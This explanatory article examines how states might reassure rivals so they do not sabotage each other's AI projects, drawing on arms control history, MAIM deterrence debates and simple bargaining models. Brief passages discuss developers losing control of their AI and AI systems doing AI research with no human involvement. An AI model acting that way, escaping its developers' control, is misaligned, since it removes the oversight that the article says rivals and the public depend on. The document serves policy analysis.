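# Transparency and reassurance measures that lower incentives to sabotage rival AI projects

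## Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

Transparency and reassurance measures are steps a state takes to try to convince a rival that attacking is unnecessary. A rival may fear what a government's advanced artificial intelligence project will lead to and have the means to disable it. To make sabotage less tempting, the government can declare how much computing power it has, give notice before it trains a large new model, let foreign observers into its data centers, promise not to use AI to dominate others, or accept limits that it would face severe consequences for breaking. Rival states have no such arrangement for AI, although the United States and China have begun talking about the subject. Claims about what would work therefore rest on the history of arms control, formal models of how states bargain, and proposals that no government has tried.

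### What an AI project consists of

Developers make a leading AI model in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialized chips. The run produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that anyone with enough chips can copy and run. A project also needs buildings to house the chips, electricity to power and cool them, and staff whose know-how is hard to replace. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run models, measured in chips or total arithmetic operations.

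In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest AI data center in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's researchers work from satellite images, building permits, company statements and occasional drone pictures, and they expect about four in five of their estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. So a private group with no spies can already tell roughly how big a project is. It is much harder to judge from the air what a site is being used for, because one site can run many jobs at once and a company may use its chips both to develop new models and to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the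 two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Most of this equipment is concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. This is partly because the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars, and partly because the supply of chips is limited. Epoch AI estimates that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, and American export controls limit what Chinese firms can make. Individual sites also differ widely in capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,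 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, this concentration of hardware probably makes projects easy to find today and possible for a capable state to disrupt. The agenda adds that this could change, because projects would be harder to find and stop if developers learned to get the same results from far fewer chips.

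### What a rival has to fear

Several American companies say openly that they want to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper's main worry is how quickly such a system could invent new weapons. Its examples include missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike and ways to locate an enemy's nuclear submarines. Either could undo the stalemate between nuclear powers.

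The pace of AI development also makes waiting look dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working on the next generation of AI. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace.

The most extreme result would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. (Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing a strategic monopoly.) It is doubtful that AI could deliver one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would take a range of difficult technical feats. But they think a rival government's belief that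 AI could deliver such an advantage could be enough to raise the risk of an attack. The fact that private companies do most of the work does little to reassure rivals. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

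A rival also has reason to fear that the project's developers will lose control of their AI, because the damage wouldn't stop at their border. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, and think it would likely end in human extinction. Many researchers put the odds much lower. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more that a race would lead governments to accept too much risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but officials who think the alternative is defeat might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI. The rival would share the consequences without having a say in the decision. Promises of good intentions don't address this fear, because the project's owners could be sincere and still lose control.

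Preventive sabotage means disabling a rival's project now because it may become dangerous later. Even a government that wants peace can be tempted to do this. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, whose 2006 model of bargaining between states explains why. Suppose two equally strong states could settle their differences today, but both know that in three years one of them will be far stronger and nothing will then stop it from breaking the settlement. The other may prefer a damaging fight now to a hopeless position later, even if neither side is mistaken about anything. Transparency measures that give full information about a project may therefore not remove the motive to attack it, unless something also limits what the stronger state can do once it is strong.

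### The debate over China's bomb

The United States considered attacking a rival's weapons project in the early 1960s, when China was building its first nuclear bomb. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled President Kennedy musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks, discussed a raid by commandos from Taiwan, and asked Moscow about acting together, which the Soviets refused to do in 1963 and again in 1964. But an April 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb did not justify serious political damage or high military risks, and its author warned that a strike could miss important facilities and that China would go on building. Burr (2014), in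 *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, thinks the study may have been influential. On September 15, 1964, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2001), President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack, though they stayed open to joint action with the Soviets. China tested its bomb on October 16. It did not then turn on its neighbors, and Burr and Richelson think few people would now dispute that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

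A single case that ended in restraint can't show how often such fear leads to an attack, but it does show how badly a government can misjudge a project that it watches from outside. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and got a uranium one. Their forecasts of Chinese behavior ran from "cautious" (analysts at the RAND Corporation) to a Pentagon office's warning that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Chinese assurances had little to do with the outcome, since Beijing announced that it would never use nuclear weapons first on the day of the test itself, after Washington had decided not to attack. Washington seems to have held back because of the risk of war, the lack of a Soviet partner, an approaching election, and China's weakness and record of military caution. The Chinese bomb of 1964 did not threaten to give China a decisive strategic advantage,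 and a state that expected its rival to gain one would have less reason to be patient.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it. They call this deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state risks losing its AI project, and a government that expects to lose its project before completion has little reason to start a race for dominance.

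The hostile acts range in severity from spying on the project, through covert interference, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on the facilities, to hostilities that spread beyond AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make these levels clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

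"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of the current situation between the AI powers. Its case consists of an analogy with nuclear deterrence and an argument that large data centers are very hard to protect. Other analysts dispute this case. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a similar scenario.

Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk, even if that belief is false. Whether the project is attacked therefore depends on the most nervous rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that states use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. A state facing such a demand has its own reason to agree, because a rival that knows more may be less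 likely to attack by mistake.

### Four terms and three tests

Discussions of this subject often conflate transparency, verification, reassurance and deterrence. If a government announces that a new campus holds 500,000 chips and will only serve chatbot customers, that is transparency, because it gives the rival information, true or not. Verification means checking the claim by means that don't depend on the government's word, such as comparing the number of chips with the cooling equipment visible from orbit or sending an inspector to count them. Reassurance means persuading the rival that nobody will attack or subjugate it if it holds back. Deterrence works through a threat, such as the rival's warning that it will disable the campus if its owner makes a bid for dominance.

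Transparency and verification do not always reassure a rival. If a government proved that it was a year away from superintelligence, its rival would be frightened. Deterrence also requires some reassurance. The threat of sabotage gives a government a reason to hold back only if it expects that holding back will spare its project. If it expects sabotage either way, it may speed up instead.

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be acting in its own interest by reassuring a rival, since a preventive war with a near-equal would be ruinous even for the likely winner. They point out that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war. They also think reassurance may be easier than it sounds. A rival is probably unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, or whether the United States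 is close to one, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

Every transparency or reassurance measure has to be believable to a suspicious rival without leaking secrets or helping an attacker.

A government's assurances are hard to believe because a government that planned to dominate others would say the same things. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it gained an advantage, then break its promise. A reassurance measure is credible to the extent that such a state couldn't carry it out, or would have to give up too much to do so.

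Secrets matter more for AI than for many weapons because the finished product is a file. An inspector could not carry a missile out of a factory, but someone who copied a model's weights would have the model. An observer at a data center may also be near machines used by customers who have nothing to do with the project, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

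China's nuclear program shows how transparency can help an attacker. One argument against a strike in 1964 was that it might miss important facilities. A full and honest declaration of China's nuclear sites might have calmed some of the officials who feared the worst, but it would also have given air planners a list of targets.

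## Identifying the fear that has to be answered

A government that wants to reassure a rival has to know what the rival fears, because evidence that addresses one fear may not address another. For example, promises of good intentions do not address the fear that developers will lose control of their AI.

### Five fears and the evidence that would answer them

The fear that gets the most attention is that the other side will pull too far ahead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the size of the gap matters, since building superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme. A rival with this fear needs evidence that the two countries' best systems are close in capability and will stay close, and counts of chips and data centers are a poor guide to that. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary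 in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, cost far less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior American policymakers. Test scores for unreleased models would be better evidence. So would figures on how much AI speeds up the developers' own research, since a lead of a few months could grow quickly once AI does the research by itself.

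A rival might instead accept that it will fall behind and worry about what the leader intends to do. Delaney notes that Washington has sometimes pursued regime change abroad, which gives Beijing a reason for distrust. But even if the United States were sure to win a confrontation, it might leave China alone if winning would slow its own economy or put some of its cities at risk. Evidence about intentions can therefore include anything that would keep domination damaging to the leader, as well as statements of purpose. Statements alone may persuade nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

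A rival that fears a developer will lose control of its AI would want evidence of how closely people check the research that AI does, which tests a system has to pass before it gets more freedom, and who can shut it down. Proof that the two sides are evenly matched would not reassure it, since two careless projects are more dangerous than one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the developer's allies to share this fear, because an accident would threaten them too.

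A rival could also believe everything in a declaration and still suspect that the real project is somewhere else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think developers might be able to work in relative secrecy by spreading their computing over many sites or building underground. Inspecting declared buildings can't rule this out. The rival needs evidence about the whole country, such as how many chips it has made or bought and whether the declared sites account for them.

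Finally, a rival may take an ordinary data center for a dangerous one. In the AI Frontiers commentary's hypothetical example, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The host could correct this mistake by showing what the chips are doing. That is difficult because a fleet of automated AI researchers and a chatbot service both consist of many running copies of a finished model, so power use alone might not be enough to tell them apart.

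### When sabotage looks worth the cost

A calculation gives a rough idea of how frightened a rival has to be before it attacks. Suppose the rival believes a project has probability p of doing it harm V. Sabotage would remove the danger with probability s, but would also do the rival harm c, counting retaliation, lost trade and the risk of a wider war.

1. If the rival holds back, it expects to lose pV.
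2. If it attacks, it pays c for certain, and the danger remains with probability 1 − s. It expects to lose c + (1 − s)pV.
3. Attacking is the better choice when c + (1 − s)pV < pV.
4. Subtracting (1 − s)pV from both sides leaves c < spV. Dividing by sV gives **p > c/(sV)**.

If c is 10, V is 200 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 10/(0.5 × 200), or 10%. A rival that puts the probability of harm at 8% expects to lose 16 by holding back and 18 by attacking, so it holds back. At 12%, it expects to lose 24 by holding back and 22 by attacking, so it attacks. These numbers are illustrative, and no government could estimate the real ones with any confidence.

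The rule extends a result in Appendix F of Patell and Guest's paper, where a state attacks if p is greater than c/V. In their model, p is the chance that a state that is restrained today will have turned aggressive by the time it holds a decisive strategic advantage, and an attack always works. If sabotage were certain to work in the example above, the threshold would be 5%. Doubt about whether it will work raises the threshold to 10%, so the rival tolerates twice as much suspicion before attacking.

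If the rival thinks its survival is at stake, V may be enormous. With V at 10,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and inspections are unlikely to bring a suspicious government's doubts that low. But c is also enormous if an attack could start a nuclear war, which is probably the best reason to think a nervous state would still hold back.

Political scientists who study preventive war use similar quantities. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied the AI case for RAND, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the variables in the published report: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Effectiveness corresponds to s and cost to c, while the other two affect p and V.

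Each measure works on one or more of these terms:

| Measure | Term | Effect on the incentive to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, notices and inspections | p | Lowers it if the facts are reassuring, raises it if they are alarming |
| Pledges and binding limits on using AI against the rival | p, and V if the limits cap the damage | Lowers it if the rival believes them |
| Threats to retaliate for sabotage | c | Lowers it, unless the threats make the project look more hostile |
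| Hardened or dispersed data centers | s | Lowers it, unless they look like preparation for a bid for dominance |
| Details of where and how a site is vulnerable | s | Raises it |

One measure can lower p but raise s. Suppose a rival in the example puts p at 9%, just under the threshold, and the other government publishes a full account of its data centers. The account lowers p to 7%, but it also makes the sites easier to hit, which raises s from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the threshold to 6.25%. Because p is now above the threshold, the rival is more likely to attack even though it is less afraid.

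Threats to retaliate raise c without disclosing anything. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks its AI infrastructure or steals a model's weights. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Such threats may deter sabotage, but they don't convince a rival that the project is harmless.

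The rule simplifies by treating sabotage as either removing the danger or failing, whereas most sabotage would only buy time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that developers who discover interference can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. So s might be better understood as the share of the expected harm that an attack prevents.

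The rule also compares attacking now with never attacking, but a real government can wait for better information. It has more reason to wait if it knows an inspection is due next month, and less if the project will soon be too well protected to stop.

Rivals also differ, so a measure that satisfies China might not be enough for Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China has strong developers of its own and can hope to catch up.

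### When honesty backfires

Honest disclosure moves a rival's estimate of p toward the truth, so it reassures the rival only if the true danger is lower than the rival had guessed. In the example, a rival that puts the danger at 8% leaves the project alone, but it attacks if the other government proves that the danger is 20%. A government in that position would have to change the project itself, for instance by limiting what the AI may do or how fast it develops, because better evidence would not reassure the rival.

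Keeping quiet may not be safe either. Suppose the rival thinks the true probability of harm is equally likely to be 2%, 8% or 20%. The average is 10%, which is not above the threshold, so the rival holds back. If governments then gain an easy and reliable way to prove how dangerous their projects are, a government at 2% will use it. The rival will conclude that a silent government must be at 8% or 20%, which averages 14%, and will attack. A government at 8% therefore has to disclose too, leaving only a government at 20% with any reason to stay silent. Because a government with an alarming project was safe while everyone kept quiet, it has a strong reason to oppose disclosure rules.

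Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state fortified its project and shrugged off demands for transparency and negotiation, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But that inference holds only if proof of peaceful intent is easy to give and reliable, and for AI it is neither. A government might refuse inspectors because it wants to protect its companies' trade secrets, or because it fears that the inspectors' reports will guide an attack. If a rival treats every refusal as proof of hostile intent, it will sometimes attack a harmless project.

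### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Analysts disagree about whether MAIM, the regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance, would keep the peace. Much of the dispute is about how well one state can judge another's project from outside, and whether AI projects should be easy or hard to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence itself creates the danger. If one state is about to gain the power to dominate the others, they will have reason to attack it whether or not anyone has written a doctrine about it. Besides stepwise escalation and inspections, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss which projects they consider intolerable, so that the impulse to attack becomes more predictable. The clearest example is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They also expect deterrence to lead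 to cooperation, because states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason.

Critics reply that nobody could tell when a project had crossed such a line. Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. AI developers advance in small steps, so a state could move toward superintelligence without ever giving its rival a clear occasion to act. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, that dozens of sites and companies are hard to watch at once, and that spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to copy it. MIRI's essay points out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research.

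According to the essay, the plan is also circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win transparency, but a state can't make a precise threat until it can see what the other side is doing, which requires transparency. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Those are easier to observe, but drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of AI.

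Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague thresholds can deter, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid. The grid is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. Their point about visibility is stronger, but the threat of sabotage gives states another reason to hide their work, which could make that work harder for rivals to see.

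*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 RAND essay by Mazarr, proposes a nearly opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also keep its AI close to the other's level, watch the other's projects carefully, and make its own infrastructure hard to destroy. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and thinks MAIM would lock both into threatening war over signs that neither could read reliably. In Mazarr's view, promises would not remove the distrust, but other measures could build on them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends relying on resilience, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

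The two camps disagree about how vulnerable projects should be to sabotage. Under MAIM, projects should stay vulnerable so that no state thinks a bid for dominance could succeed. That vulnerability also lowers the threshold for attack, so MAIM is stabilizing only if it reduces bids for dominance by a larger margin. Under Mazarr's plan, projects should be hard to disable so that sabotage isn't worth trying, but a state with a well-protected project may be more willing to bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence, warns about partial protection. If projects became immune to hacking and covert interference, leaving ballistic missiles as the only threat, the situation would be dangerously unstable.

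How much reassurance rivals need depends largely on how quickly one state could gain a decisive lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment offers a chance of absolute dominance. If that is right, rivals have time to adjust, and promises backed by resilience may be enough to reassure them. If a lead could open up within months, rivals would have much more reason to attack and much less time to find out whether an attack was warranted.

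### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that preceded the RAND report, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, the state that is behind needs reassurance too, because the leader may attack it to stay ahead. RAND also summarizes an article in which Burdette and three colleagues describe six ways AI could lead to war, including preventive attack, and explain why it probably won't.

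In the passages that Clark quotes, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever gets there first to keep them. Clark concludes that officials who come to understand how powerful AI could be may also become more willing to attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt to one another, and that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories in a war between great powers. Leaders who shared that view would set V lower.

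Delaney gives the most explicit numbers. The estimate has three steps:

- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 25%. The first two steps alone give a 42% chance of sabotage serious enough to cause that delay. These are one analyst's personal estimates, and Delaney acknowledges that the steps influence one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The estimates are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low figure for war, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert damage as well as missile strikes.

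Games and models may give Delaney's higher figure less support than they seem to. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on a board game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Its developers found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. MIRI's essay reports that its author had often seen the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other in such exercises, but had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development. However, players risk nothing by attacking, so they may act more boldly than a real cabinet would.

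RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race to AGI mathematically and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. The model begins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. With those payoffs, transparency alone can't bring peace, because each side would sabotage even a rival it knew to be peaceful. If leaders instead prefer shared restraint to a risky victory, they are in a different game, where each side holds back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and transparency could matter a great deal. Neither the games nor the model can show which preferences real leaders have.

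Wildeford and Delaney think habit also protects AI projects, since most governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. That protection has weakened. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop an AI project. Delaney expects that fighting over Taiwan would likewise make attacks on American AI infrastructure seem less outlandish.

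### What is known about Chinese views

Chinese leaders do not seem as frightened as MAIM's supporters expect them to become. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts by most accounts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They see the competition as gradual and think that using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence.

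*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a more recent study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that human-level AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. It also concludes that this is not the main goal for Chinese developers, as it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. The study notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. All of this comes from outside observers, who can't see what China's leaders and intelligence services tell one another in private.

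American writing could change Chinese views. A CNAS report recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese effort to build human-level AI. An AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as suggesting military strikes. A Chinese official who reads only the summary may well conclude that China's own projects are in danger.

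Reassurance can also alarm a rival that wasn't worried. If Beijing doubts that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, an American promise never to exploit one could suggest that Washington expects to have one soon. Evidence that a data center is ordinary, or that developers are keeping control of their AI, carries less of this risk.

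## The trade-off between proving compliance and exposing yourself

A full account of a country's data centers can reassure a rival but also show it where to strike. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the same problem is the main reason governments have seldom succeeded in limiting weapons. They call it the transparency-security trade-off: information that proves a state is keeping its promises can also help the other side attack or outbuild it.

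### Two conditions for a deal

Arms races are puzzling because they waste money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who can foresee how a race would end could agree on that outcome and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the full explanation, because a state could let in enough inspectors to make secret cheating hopeless. That leaves the question of why states refuse to let them in.

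Their model has two states, called here the builder and the watcher. The builder could develop a new weapon in secret. The watcher could respond by attacking, backing a coup, imposing sanctions or arming itself. The model treats all of these responses as one costly act, so it also covers preventive sabotage. A deal saves the cost of both the weapon and the response. The watcher can pass the saving on to the builder as better terms, and withdraw those terms if it catches the builder cheating.

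Suppose that in each round a secret attempt costs the builder k and succeeds with probability a, and that success is worth G. Let t be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and D the saving that the builder would forfeit. Leaving out the discount for future rounds, the builder keeps its promise only if

**[a + (1 − a)t] × D ≥ aG − k**

The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone learns of the weapon or because monitoring catches it. The right-hand side is the builder's expected gain. If a is 0.1, G is 100, k is 2 and D is 20, the expected gain is 8, so the chance of discovery must be at least 40%, which requires t to be at least 33%. If G rises to 150, t must be at least 61%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more a secret success would shift the balance of power, the closer the monitoring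 has to be. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on all nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a cap of 100 weapons, because cheating on the ban would matter more.

The other condition protects the builder. Inspectors may learn things that make an attack more likely to succeed, and the watcher may then prefer attacking to keeping the deal. The builder, for its part, could expel the inspectors and start building. If the value of attacking to the watcher and the value of expulsion to the builder add up to more than everything the two have to share, no terms can satisfy both. This puts a ceiling on t, so a deal with inspections is possible only if

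**lowest t that deters cheating ≤ highest t that is safe for the builder**

With a floor of 33%, a deal is possible if inspections stay safe up to 50%. If they become dangerous beyond 20%, no level of inspection is both safe and sufficient, and a deal is possible only if the watcher's satellites and spies can reach 33% without the builder's help.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however powerful the weapon and however quickly the builder could make it. A watcher that saw everything would be no worse off with a deal than without one. So even the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage from AI would not rule out an agreement if monitoring could be made harmless to the side being monitored. However, the model assumes that both sides know what the weapon is worth and that monitoring never raises a false alarm.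 Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that deals get harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, and monitoring AI would probably produce many, since an ordinary data center can look like a dangerous one.

The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can each build arms and monitor the other, which is closer to the situation of the United States and China. In this version, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

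### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since Allied officials had successfully supervised Germany's disarmament after 1918, but Britain opposed them because they would have shown how weakly armed it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard." Had France learned of this weakness, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise of protection against Germany. A government that trails in AI could have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

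Both superpowers saw the problem early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide but would expose more American secrets. A 1963 paper for the American arms control agency said that Moscow's main worry about inspections was that access to Soviet territory might give the Americans more targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

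Satellites removed the need for inspections in some cases. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, verified by extensive inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By the 1972 SALT I agreement, satellites could reliably count missile silos but not the missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

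The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how a change in inspection methods can make a deal possible. It banned missiles that traveled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The Soviets made one of the banned missiles in the same factory as a similar-looking permitted one, so ordinary inspections would have revealed details of the permitted missile. The two sides settled on more limited inspections, with a sensor at the factory that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

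Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq, which obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s because it feared inspections would help the United States overthrow its regime. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off may explain only part of those races. The INF comparison is the most persuasive evidence because the states and the missiles stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But the Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds of talks, so political will may explain part of the result.

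### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since asked which technologies make the trade-off severe. They compare weapons on two properties. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum monitoring needed to verify compliance. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. With wider use, inspectors see more unrelated secrets, which lowers the most monitoring a state will accept.

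| | Few other uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections at a tolerable risk | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. Engineers can adapt delivery-planning software to coordinate a swarm of drones, and the data center running it would look the same from outside. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to examine the systems themselves, and in doing so they might also learn about weapons, intelligence work and commercial products.

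Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and Perry World House. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but inspecting a general-purpose AI model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data.

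Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on distinctive chips, or keep them on separate networks, and auditors would check compliance. States outside the group would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing customers. American chemical firms similarly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than risk losing up to $600 million a year. There is a precedent for making a technology easier to recognize. Long-range missiles and space rockets once used similar launch pads, but satellites could tell them apart after the superpowers moved their missiles into underground silos.

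The cartel offers little reassurance to a rival that fears superintelligence. A watermark on a military drone shows who built it, but a company could develop a decisive system as a civilian product. Vaynman and Volpe also say that a cartel is possible only if being first to human-level AI does not give a state an overwhelming chance to eliminate its adversaries. A state considering preventive sabotage would probably believe that being first does give that chance.

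### A treaty limited to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they think a treaty on superintelligence alone could work. Developers would need the largest data centers, filled with recognizable AI chips, which would set the project apart from most civilian work. No army or industry can depend on superintelligence before it exists. Governments could protect other secrets by keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

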